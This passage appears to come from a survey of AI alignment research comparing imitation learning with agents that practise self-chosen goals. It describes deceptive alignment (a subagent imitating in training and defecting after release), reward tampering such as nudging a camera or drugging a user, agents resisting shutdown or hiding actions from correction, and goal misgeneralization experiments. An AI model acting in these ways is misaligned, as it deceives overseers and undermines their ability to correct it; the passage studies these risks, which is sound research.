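This works only if the data contain cases where the right and wrong copies behave differently. Suppose the wrong copy plans years ahead, while people plan weeks ahead, and the two copies differ on one recorded decision in a million. For that decision, the right copy assigns the person's actual choice a probability of 0.99, and the wrong copy assigns it 0.01. Behavioural cloning scores a policy by the logarithm of these probabilities, so the wrong copy scores $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ points lower than the right copy on that decision and the same on all the others.

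Over a million recorded decisions, the wrong copy loses 4.6 points in total, which a mild preference for simpler models could offset, but over a trillion it loses 4.6 million. The reply therefore succeeds for models trained on a large part of everything people have written, which contains many examples of people settling for less than they could get. It is much less convincing for a robot trained on a few hundred recordings of washing up. That robot might well respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way no person would, though it would probably also be too incompetent to do much harm.

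### A hidden agent inside the imitator

A more elaborate worry is that training could produce an agent that only pretends to imitate. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitation learners roughly like this:

1. Training produces a neural network in which one part, a subagent, has a goal of its own and controls the output.
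2. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training determine how training changes it, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
3. It therefore imitates people well during training, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. After release, it stops imitating and pursues the goal.

Such a network would score as well in training as an honest imitator, so researchers could not tell them apart by their scores. This is known as deceptive alignment. According to Cohen and Hutter, the 2019 paper presents it only as a possibility, and its examples involve reinforcement learning agents, not imitators.

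The first of their two objections concerns the subagent's beliefs. A subagent survives training only if it helps the network predict what people do. To do that, it needs to understand only the computation it is part of, which ends as soon as the prediction is made. Nothing in training pushes it to believe in a future where its present outputs bring benefits.

This objection is weaker for language models than for most imitators, because a language model's training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and release such models. The model would still have to apply these facts to itself, and pure next-word prediction does little to encourage this. But developers usually go on to train a chat model to answer as an AI system with a name and a maker, which does encourage it.

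The other objection is that the subagent could not protect itself. Cohen and Hutter argue that another part of the network must be predicting people, and that the subagent only approves that part's answers during training. Something much simpler could do this, so training would tend to replace the subagent or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent and the predictor share parameters, it is harder to remove the subagent without damaging the predictor, although Cohen and Hutter still expect the subagent to gradually disappear.

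The rebuttal shows that nobody has given a good reason to expect deceptive alignment from pure imitation. It doesn't rule this out, and it barely addresses networks that later go through reinforcement learning, which could preserve a subagent because it is useful. The question is still open enough that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases a safety argument partly on the "exponential sparsity of deceptive predictors" and discusses objections to it.

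Cohen and Hutter also address a simpler way for an imitator to go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has pointed out that a model able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. They answer that a plan inside the model has no effect until something carries it out. A model might work out which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers are made unless somebody sends the emails. Many AI agents can now send emails, so for them the protection depends on whether the output is what a person would have done.

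Another possibility, from a short story by Gwern Branwen, is that a model treats its own situation as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the villain's plan would fail even if someone connected the author's keyboard to the internet. This is a good answer to the risk of world domination but a poor one to the risk of smaller crimes, because authors do know how a character lies to a colleague or copies a secret file.

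### When developers add rewards to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter's case is for pure imitators, and most language-model agents are not pure imitators. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, and often try to keep what is good about the imitator by penalising the new policy for straying from it. The new policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

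where $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In 2024 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued that staying close to an imitator in this way may not keep a reinforcement learner safe.

A policy can stay close to an imitator on average and still corrupt its own reward. Suppose a camera counts shelved cups and the robot's reward is the count. The people in the recordings almost never nudge the camera, so the imitator gives that action a probability of one in a thousand. If the new policy always nudges the camera at that moment and otherwise copies the imitator exactly, the total difference between the policies is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Over 10,000 actions, the average difference is 0.0007 per action, so the policy looks like an almost perfect imitation even though the count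 is wrong all day.

The penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want it to hold. A sensible imitator has little evidence there about what a person would do, so it spreads its probability over many actions. If it gives 50 actions 2% each, the new policy can pick any one of them for a penalty of only 3.9. A larger $\beta$ penalizes every departure more heavily, including the useful ones that the extra training was meant to produce.

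### A goal that people can read

The safety case for self-chosen goals relies on the policy's goal input. People can set, read, log and change this goal, and an owner can veto it before the robot moves. The agent has also never copied human ambition, resentment or fear of death, so if nothing else in its training gave it aims, its only aim is the logged goal.

Language-model agents also take an explicit goal, the user's instructions, and English is easier to read than a list of coordinates. But training ties a goal-conditioned policy's behaviour more closely to its input, because the policy earned reward only for reaching the goal it was given. Language models first learn to respond to instructions by imitating people, who misunderstand them, argue about them and sometimes ignore them.

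But people also refuse some instructions for good reasons. Suppose someone gives the robot trained on self-chosen goals a target state in which the pantry door is locked and the owner is inside. The policy treats this like any other target, and the better it is at reaching arbitrary states, the more reliably it will lock the owner in. An agent that can reach any state will therefore carry out the goals of whoever controls its input. An imitator trained on broad human data has at least been exposed to the idea of refusing.

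Designers could add a filter that rejects harmful goals before they reach the agent. The filter would need the judgement about harm that pretraining left out, and the obvious source is human data. It would have to assess the route to the target state as well as the state itself, because an agent could cause harm while producing a harmless arrangement of cups.

When the agent infers its goal from a demonstration, the goal it logs is only an estimate of what the demonstrator wanted. Logging an explicit goal makes a wrong estimate easier to catch only if someone who knows what the demonstrator wanted checks the log in time.

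### Why most goals favour staying switched on

An agent without human motives might still resist being switched off, because that would get in the way of almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022), proved theorems about this general kind of power-seeking, though Turner later came to doubt their relevance. A count much simpler than their mathematics is enough to explain the basic idea.

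Suppose the robot's world has 100 possible end states. The robot is off in one of them and on in the other 99, each of which has a different arrangement of the kitchen. The owner is reaching for the switch, and the robot can either let her press it or move out of reach. It should let her if its goal is to be off, and move away if its goal is any of the other 99 states. If all the goals are equally likely, there is a 99% chance that the best policy is to avoid the switch. With $n$ possible arrangements, that chance is $n/(n+1)$, which grows with the number of arrangements the robot could reach by staying on.

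The count doesn't depend on the robot wanting to survive. It does depend on the assumptions that every goal is equally likely, that the robot always acts optimally, and that it understands what the switch does. Real owners don't choose goals at random, and training doesn't produce perfect agents, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the few that people use.

Whether a robot has a reason to resist being switched off also depends on how the designers describe the state. If the state lists only the positions of cups, the robot has a reason to resist until the cup is on the shelf, but not afterwards, because the goal stays met when the robot is off. If the state also includes the robot's power supply, the robot has a reason to resist the whole time, unless the goal leaves the power supply unspecified.

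One common pretraining method comes uncomfortably close to meeting the assumption about goals. It sets the least-visited states as practice goals to spread practice widely, so nearly all of the robot's practice goals would reward it for avoiding the switch. This matters only if the practice kitchen has a switch that the robot can affect. If the designers leave it out, the robot will not have practised evading it. Whether it would work out how to do so later depends on how well it plans in unfamiliar situations.

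An imitator is less likely to resist interruption because it does what a person would probably do, and people usually put up with interruptions. It doesn't choose actions by how well they serve a goal. This advantage disappears to the extent that developers later train it to achieve goals as effectively as possible.

### Rewards built from measurements

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose another way to align an agent that learns mainly from experience with what people want. They object to rewarding actions that experts approve in advance, because experts can fail to recognise a better strategy, as they did with AlphaGo's move 37. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, an agent that suggests a cake recipe would be rewarded based on whether someone who ate the cake said it was tasty, rather than on an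 expert's opinion of the recipe.

The user then decides which measurements count. If she types "improve my fitness", a neural network turns this into a reward based on signals such as her heart rate, sleep duration and step count. If she wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be her exam results. The network also adjusts the reward based on how satisfied she says she is.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises the sum of a reward $r_\theta$ computed from the signals. At the upper level, the system adjusts $\theta$, the numbers that determine how the signals are combined, so that users give better feedback on what $\pi_\theta$ does. The user rather than the agent sets the goals, and a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning from experience.

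Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret. They also claim three safety advantages for their proposal. An agent that keeps learning can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People can correct a bad reward step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the planet's resources. Learning from the physical world takes time, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials, and this may slow down AI that improves itself.

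This last advantage would not help much if the agents learned in simulation. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), published by Lightspeed, one of the lead investors in Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, says the company's system will learn by acting in "engineering environments". Ineffable has also hired Junhyuk Oh, who was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. Neither learning in these environments nor automating research requires waiting for the results of a drug trial.

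Byrnes tests the proposal on its own fitness example. If the agent's reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could increase it by forcing her to exercise forever under threat of death. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If sleep means hours unconscious, it could drug her. Adding her satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to threaten her into giving positive feedback, or to alter her so that she gives it willingly.

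Byrnes doesn't think the upper level helps. Suppose the system can choose among rewards built from 100 different signals, and each possible reward leads a powerful agent to do something terrible. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit", where even a clever method for choosing a reward can't find a safe one.

Byrnes accepts that today people would notice the paint shaker and fix the reward. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it would treat the correction as an obstacle and hide what it was doing. Rewarding the agent only for results in the next hour might prevent this, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

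Byrnes's examples show that feedback alone isn't enough. It works on mistakes that the user can see and undo, and a capable agent has a reason to make its mistakes hard to see. But he hasn't proved that every reward in the pit is dangerous. He supports the claim with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward that somebody writes down. He thinks that a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody knows what it is. His bleakest predictions also don't apply to a fitness app, because they assume an agent strong enough to overpower its users.

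Byrnes's objections also don't fully apply to an agent pretrained on self-chosen goals. That agent has pursued thousands of different goals, and during practice it had no reason to keep any of them after an attempt ended. It would therefore have less reason than Byrnes's agent to protect a goal from correction. If its makers then give it a single long-running reward, such as the user's fitness, this difference may disappear, and his objections would then apply in full.

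Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggested that people fear future AIs because the AIs are unfamiliar, and pointed out that they "don't even exist yet". Silver has been more cautious. On a DeepMind podcast in 2025, he said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would stop making paperclips when people became distressed, but he also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

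His investors have added little since then. Lightspeed wrote in April 2026 that it backed Silver partly because he has thought carefully about what it means to release such systems, but it described no method for making them safe. Sequoia Capital says Ineffable will use no human data at all, which would make Lightspeed's assurance matter more.

### What each side has to assume

The case for imitation depends on whether a model that copies people keeps their limits, both in situations the data didn't cover and after developers train it to get results. If reinforcement learning easily removes those limits, then Cohen and Hutter have shown safety only for a kind of agent that few developers want to sell.

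The case for self-chosen goals holds only if the goal input governs what the agent does, and long practice has not given the agent other lasting tendencies, such as keeping its options open or treating people as obstacles. Somebody must also be able to supply a goal that is harmless when pursued competently. If either condition fails, people may have a readable record of a goal that does not explain what the agent did.

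## Experiments with agents that practise their own goals

Most of the agents that researchers have built to practise their own goals are small and act in simulated worlds. Researchers mainly tested the agents' skill, such as whether they could reach a goal or match an expert's score. A few studies also looked at what agents end up practising when nobody steers them, which bears more directly on safety.

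### How contrastive IRL trains an agent

Contrastive IRL, the method of Wantlin and colleagues, starts with an agent that moves at random and stores the states it visits. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It picks the stored state that it has visited least and makes that its next goal.
2. It tries to reach the goal and stores what happens.
3. It uses stored attempts to improve its goal-conditioned policy.
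4. It uses them to improve a second network, which estimates the goal behind a series of states and actions.

After training, the second network estimates the goal of one new demonstration, and the policy pursues it.

Wantlin and colleagues call their goal-proposal rule GoalKDE, after kernel density estimation, a standard way to measure how crowded different regions of a dataset are. The rule places a small bell curve $K$ on each of the $N$ stored states $s_i$ and averages them:

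$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(s-s_i).$$

A state with few neighbours gets a low value, and the stored state with the lowest value becomes the next goal. For example, if a cup has stood on the lower shelf a hundred times and on the upper shelf once, the robot will practise putting it on the upper shelf.

Which states count as rare also depends on the units the designers choose. Suppose the robot records positions in millimetres and temperatures in hundreds of degrees. Moving a cup by a centimetre changes the state by 10 units, while heating a hob by 200 degrees changes it by only 2, so the robot would spend its time moving cups.

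The policy learns with the help of a critic, a network that scores how useful an action is for reaching a goal. The critic trains on a batch of moments from past attempts, each paired with a state that came later in the same attempt. It learns to match each moment to its own later state rather than to the others in the batch. If it learns this perfectly, its score is

$$f(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

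where $p(g\mid s,a)$ is how likely $g$ is to come later if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is overall. For example, if the cup later stands on the shelf in 30% of cases after a certain movement, but in only 3% of cases overall, the score is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The policy learns to prefer actions with high scores, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness.

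An agent can learn from reaching a state it wasn't aiming for. For example, a robot that drops a cup while reaching for the top shelf learns something about how to get a cup onto the floor. This makes practice efficient, because failed attempts are still useful, but it also makes the robot better at producing states that nobody wants.

The goal-inference network processes each step of a trajectory separately, using the state and action to produce a bell curve over possible goals. Multiplying these curves gives the overall estimate. In the tests, this worked better than feeding the whole trajectory into the network at once. It also works on unfinished demonstrations, and the estimate narrows as the agent observes more of the demonstration.

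However, a product of bell curves is another bell curve, so it has only one peak. Suppose a demonstration fits two goals equally well, a shelf at 1.8 metres and an oven at 0.6 metres. A single curve fitted to both would centre on 1.2 metres, where there may be nothing to put a cup on. The network can widen the curve to represent uncertainty, but it cannot represent "either the shelf or the oven". An owner who checked the robot's logged goal would see a height she never intended.

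### How well it imitated

Wantlin and colleagues tested the method on three main simulated robots. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, Pusher is an arm that pushes an object to a chosen spot, and Ant is a four-legged robot that walks to a point on the floor. For each robot, they sampled 2,000 goals and had an expert pursue each one. The imitator saw each attempt and had to do the same. Its score was its reward as a share of the expert's average reward.

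The experts were policies that Wantlin and colleagues had trained, also by contrastive learning, on the same distribution of goals as the test. These policies fit the method's assumption of a noisily rational demonstrator far better than a person would, because people have habits, get interrupted and care about things other than the goal.

Contrastive IRL beat every baseline in all three environments. At each step, one baseline found the most similar moment in the demonstration and repeated the expert's action. Others used forward-backward representations or HILP, another way to pretrain agents without rewards. Contrastive IRL also beat a forward-backward agent trained on 2,000 of the expert's trajectories.

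Much of contrastive IRL's lead came from its skill at reaching goals. When Wantlin and colleagues gave both methods only the last state of the demonstration, the forward-backward agent still earned a small fraction of contrastive IRL's score. It did better when given the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred, but still scored lower.

The tests also make the goal easy to infer. In all three environments, the expert can reach its target and stay there, so the last state of a demonstration is usually a good guess at the goal. The hallway and wedding examples are nearly the opposite, because the demonstrator spends most of her time getting to the goal.

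Goal inference still caused errors. Wantlin and colleagues measured how much the trained agent's score improved when they gave it the true goal. For Pusher, most of the shortfall from the expert's score came from inferring the wrong goal. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring an objective, and it shows that the agent had the skill to do better but was aiming at the wrong place. For Ant, most of the shortfall probably arose because the goals GoalKDE had chosen for practice differed from those in the test.

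Wantlin and colleagues also compared GoalKDE with practice on the test goals themselves, which they call oracle sampling. GoalKDE did almost perfectly on Reacher but had more room for improvement on Ant and Pusher. In the maze tests, layouts grew from 20 by 20 to 32 by 32 and then 36 by 48, and training grew from 40 million to 120 million steps. GoalKDE kept up its performance in the larger mazes, while oracle sampling fell behind and failed. This is probably because an untrained agent almost never reaches a distant test goal, so it learns little from trying. GoalKDE picks only places the agent has already been, which lets practice spread outwards.

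Another experiment used experts trained to make the Ant run forward, jump or flip, with rewards that were not defined by a goal state. Contrastive IRL again came closer to the experts' rewards than the forward-backward and HILP agents did. But a position on the floor cannot describe a flip, so Wantlin and colleagues first had to extend the goal space to include height and either linear or angular velocity. Training increased from 30 million steps to 600 million. Although the agent chose its own goals, it chose them from a space designed by people who knew which tasks were coming.

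All of these results come from simulation. Wantlin and colleagues trained each type of policy with a single random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also did not measure harm or side effects. On the walking task, the score depends on how much time the Ant spends at its target, so an Ant that knocked over objects on its way would score as well as one that avoided them and arrived at the same time.

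### Practising at the edge of ability

GoalKDE ignores how well the agent can already do something. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, proposes a method called ULEE that chooses goals by difficulty instead. The difficulty of a goal $g$ is the agent's failure rate after it has had time to practise:

$$d(g)=1-\text{success rate over the last } K \text{ attempts}.$$

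In the experiments $K$ was 5. A goal that the agent fails at first but soon masters therefore counts as easy.

For each new practice world, a separate goal-search policy explores for two episodes of 256 moves, and every fifteenth state becomes a candidate goal. A third network predicts each candidate's difficulty, and ULEE picks a goal at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. The goal-search policy earns more reward for reaching states that would be harder for the main policy to reach, so the two policies improve together.

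A kitchen robot that chose its goals by GoalKDE's rule would practise smashing plates until it had seen plenty of smashed plates. Under ULEE's rule, it would stop as soon as it could smash them reliably, which would not take long, but it could continue to practise balancing a plate on its edge for much longer.

If a robot trained in an occupied house, ULEE's rule could lead it to practise specifically the goals that people sometimes manage to prevent, although nobody has tested this. Suppose the robot's goal is to put a cup on the counter, and its owner may put the cup away. The goal is too hard to practise if she always stops the robot and too easy if she never interferes. If the robot succeeds half the time, the difficulty is 0.5, in the middle of the range, so the robot could practise the goal.

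Pappalardo tested ULEE in grid worlds of four or six rooms containing objects that change when the agent combines them. After 5 billion steps of training, the agent faced tasks it had never seen. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent acting at random or one trained with DIAYN, an older method that learns a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Its average score rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. But it still struggled in the harder worlds, scoring nothing on 60% of the tasks in two of the three sets.

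The designer's choice of goal space made a large difference here too. Pappalardo trained one version of the agent whose goals were counts of each kind of object on the grid, and another whose goals were exact layouts, including the agent's position. On a standard door-unlocking test, the first version scored 0.75 out of 1 and the second scored 0.02. In empty rooms, where the agent only has to walk somewhere, the second did at least as well as the first. Picking up a key changes the count of objects but walking across a room does not, so an agent that practises counts has to learn to handle objects.

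ULEE also lacks the main safety attraction of self-chosen goals, because its trained policy has no goal input for an owner to check. Pappalardo deliberately left out this input so that the agent could handle tasks whose goal is unknown or that it cannot represent. The agent instead adapts its behaviour using the rewards it receives, which it retains from one attempt to the next.

### What agents learn when variety is the only aim

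Unsupervised skill discovery is a close relative of goal practice. The agent learns a collection of behaviours, called skills, and selects one with a code $z$ that works much like a goal input. In many recent methods, the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z,$$

where $\phi$ is a learned map of the agent's world and $z$ is a direction on that map. Each skill earns reward by travelling as far as it can in its own direction, so together the skills cover a lot of ground.

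This reward has no term for how the agent travels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with METRA, a leading method of this kind, and it mostly learned to roll. Yang (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, describes a two-legged "cheetah" that learned to roll in all directions for the same reason. Rolling is a reasonable way to cover ground, but it could damage a real robot.

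Agents that aim only for variety also go where they shouldn't. Kim and colleagues declared the left half of an area hazardous, and METRA's skills covered both halves. The agent had no information that the left half was hazardous and could have avoided it only by chance, so the result confirms little more than that seeking coverage doesn't make an agent cautious. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a cooking robot that practises varied skills with a kitchen knife and learns to hurt someone, because it treats a person as no more important than any other part of the room.

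### Putting human guidance back

The simplest remedy is to specify what the agent must avoid. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) does this for skill discovery on real robots, where a fall can break the machine. The user lists the safe states and supplies a cost function $c(s)$ that is positive only outside them. Training then looks for varied skills whose expected discounted total cost is at most zero. If safe states have a negative cost, a long safe stretch can offset a fall, but setting their cost to zero prevents this. With either setting, the method covers only the dangers that someone anticipated when listing the safe states.

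Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, instead uses videos to train a network to tell desirable movements from undesirable ones, then multiplies the skill-discovery reward by the network's output. If the network gives a running step 0.9 and a rolling step 0.1, running gets nine times the reward for the same distance. With four "do" videos of running and four "don't" videos of random movement, the four-legged robot learned to run upright. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. In the area with a hazardous half, the guided agent stayed mostly on the safe side.

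Eight videos is very little input, and for these tasks none of them were human demonstrations. The "do" videos showed policies that Kim and colleagues had trained for over 2 million steps on a hand-written reward, and the "don't" videos came from an existing dataset of mostly random behaviour. To get a new behaviour this way, a person would have to find a robot that could already do it. The method also completed more of six set tasks than METRA did in a simulated kitchen, but there it used a whole dataset of good examples.

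When Kim and colleagues rewarded good behaviour without penalising bad behaviour, the agent struggled to learn to run. Ordinary recordings of people contain few examples labelled as things to avoid, so they may teach less about caution than their size suggests. The researchers also compared their method with hand-written rewards, which were easier to write for where a robot may go than for how it should move. Hand-written rewards worked very well for keeping the agent out of half the area, but poorly for making the cheetah run without flipping, because running sometimes set off the penalty for flipping.

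*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) presents HaSD, a method that shows a person two stretches of the agent's behaviour, records which one the person prefers and learns a reward $r_H$ that predicts these choices. The agent then maximises $\alpha r_H$ plus the usual reward for variety, where $\alpha$ sets how much the preferences count. The paper warns against using a negative $\alpha$, which would make the agent learn the skills that people like least.

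In one test, agents used their skills to reach 1,000 goals in a simulated room with four hazardous areas, without any further information about the hazards. Passing through a hazard counted against an agent.

| What the agent learned from | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variety only (DIAYN) | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| Variety only (LSD, the method HaSD builds on) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and preferences together (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
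| Preferences first, then variety (SMERL+PbRL) | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences cut the safety penalty by 44%, and the agent lost only one goal in a hundred. Putting preferences first cut the penalty further, but the agent then failed to reach almost a third of its goals. All the agents still entered hazards sometimes.

HaSD needed far more human input than eight videos. Its settings for this kind of room specify ten rounds of 128 comparisons, or 1,280 in all. With only 40, it was about as badly aligned as the agent without guidance. In most of the experiments, a formula that already included the location of the hazards made the comparisons instead of a person. Hussonnois and colleagues also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour and got similar but noisier results. That is one comparison every two or three seconds, which is feasible for paths drawn on a map but less so for judging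 whether a robot is behaving considerately.

An agent can also look safe because it can't do much. Hussonnois and colleagues tested five simulated robots in a more realistic room. With three of them, the method without guidance failed to learn useful skills, so the robots rarely reached the hazards and recorded few safety violations. A low accident count is therefore weak evidence of a safe objective unless the agent was capable of causing accidents.

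Hussonnois and colleagues compared their two methods, and the results support the point that checking a robot's target states is not enough. The 2023 method uses people's preferences to find acceptable regions and then learns skills for reaching them. When they tested it again in 2025, it chose safe goals but reached some in ways that people would reject. Their other method, HaSD, therefore judges the whole path.

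Recent work tries to learn more from less human feedback. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, first use the agent's own unlabelled experience to arrange similar behaviours close together, so each human judgement of one behaviour also provides information about those near it. They report that their agents avoided hazardous behaviour with minimal feedback. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label what behaviours mean, but only when a label is needed.

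### Letting a language model choose what to practise

A model trained on human data can also guide the agents. In Yang's method, such a model scores how well each state fits a person's intentions, and these scores adjust the agents' reward for varied behaviour. The agents stopped flipping and rolling and kept out of hazardous areas.

An earlier system, OMNI, used a language model to decide which tasks were worth practising. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) were more concerned with agents practising uninteresting tasks than with danger. An agent can keep rearranging silverware in slightly different ways forever, and each arrangement will be new to it. A popular method, known as learning progress, has the agent practise tasks on which its success rate is changing, but this doesn't rule out trivial tasks, because the agent can make progress on an endless number of those too.

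Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and mixed them with 90 dull variations and 1,023 tasks that the agent could not do. They gave the language model GPT-3 a description of the game, a few examples of how to choose and a list of what the agent could already do. GPT-3 then sorted the other tasks into interesting and boring, and boring tasks became a thousand times less likely to be selected for the agent to practise.

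An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, and one that followed learning progress learned 9. With GPT-3's judgements added, the agent learned 14, and its average success rate on the 15 tasks rose from 52% to 78%. It also learned more tasks overall, 82 compared with 55, even though it ignored the dull ones. The human input was the prompt and the enormous amount of human writing used to train GPT-3, and nobody had to label anything during the agent's training.

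OMNI improved agents' skill, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the language model would steer an agent away from harmful tasks. They also decided in advance which tasks counted as boring, mostly repeats such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. Still, OMNI shows how an agent can practise without demonstrations while using an imitation-trained model to judge what matters. Pappalardo suggests a similar addition to ULEE, in which models that handle both images and text would help propose goals. An agent built this way would inherit some human priorities and faults through these models.

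### Avoiding a place or avoiding a danger

The guided agents behaved better, but the experiments don't establish what they had learned to avoid. In the room with four hazards, the hazards never moved and the agent's only inputs were its own two coordinates, so it could have learned to keep away from four places but not to recognise a hazard. Some of Hussonnois and colleagues' other robots could sense the hazards, but those hazards also stayed in fixed positions.

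Kim and colleagues' test has the same ambiguity. Every "do" video showed movement to the right and every "don't" video showed movement to the left, so an agent that learned to go right would score as well as one that learned to avoid danger. Moving the hazard to the other side would have distinguished the two agents, because one that had only learned to go right would have walked into it.

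## Experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal

Moving a hazard or a target after training can reveal what an agent has learned to avoid or pursue. Researchers have run such tests on agents trained with correct rewards, and some of those agents pursued a goal other than the intended one. The results help show whether an agent's goal depends more on the source of its training data or on the variety of situations in that data.

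### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this test to illustrate goal misgeneralization. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to earn any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for it to rely on memorised routes, and became good at reaching the coin.

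Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same score in every level the agent had seen.

Next, the researchers trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the error, and moving it in more levels reduced the error further. Such levels may help even without rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without receiving reward information on them.

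A few exceptions in training aren't always enough to teach an agent the right goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese it had to find was always in the top right corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around that corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Inspecting the CoinRun agent would not have shown clearly what goal it was pursuing. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. An engineer who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

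In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Its internal state did not seem to represent the coin. An agent that practised reaching goals it set itself might do better, because it would have to notice the coin to reach goals that involve it, but only if the designers included the coin in the goal space.

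### The wrong goal can be to imitate

Longer practice games can also add variety. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always faced monsters. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games learned to switch to apples.

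In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It trained by reinforcement learning alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

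An agent can learn to imitate even when it is rewarded only for getting the task right. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so it would learn whom to follow. A robot that infers goals from its owner's behaviour might need similar experience, since owners also make mistakes.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. The examples show that it can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

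### Searching for situations that separate two goals

If 2% of levels can make such a difference, it would help to find those levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with an adversary, a program that chooses the agent's training levels. It looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its expected score falls far short of the best possible. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret is

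$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. The adversary tries to make regret as high as possible, while the agent tries to make it as low as possible. This is the minimax regret objective.

Suppose a mouse gets one point for reaching some cheese, which is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.999 on average, ignoring the discount. Ordinary training does little to change this policy, because a perfect one would score only 0.001 more. But in the remaining maze, the mouse scores 0 when it could have scored 1, a regret of 1. An adversary that selects mazes with high regret will choose that maze repeatedly, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

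An adversary that looked only for low scores might choose mazes where a wall separates the mouse from the cheese. The mouse would fail there whatever its goal, so it would learn nothing about the difference between cheese and corners. Its regret in those mazes is zero, because no policy could do better.

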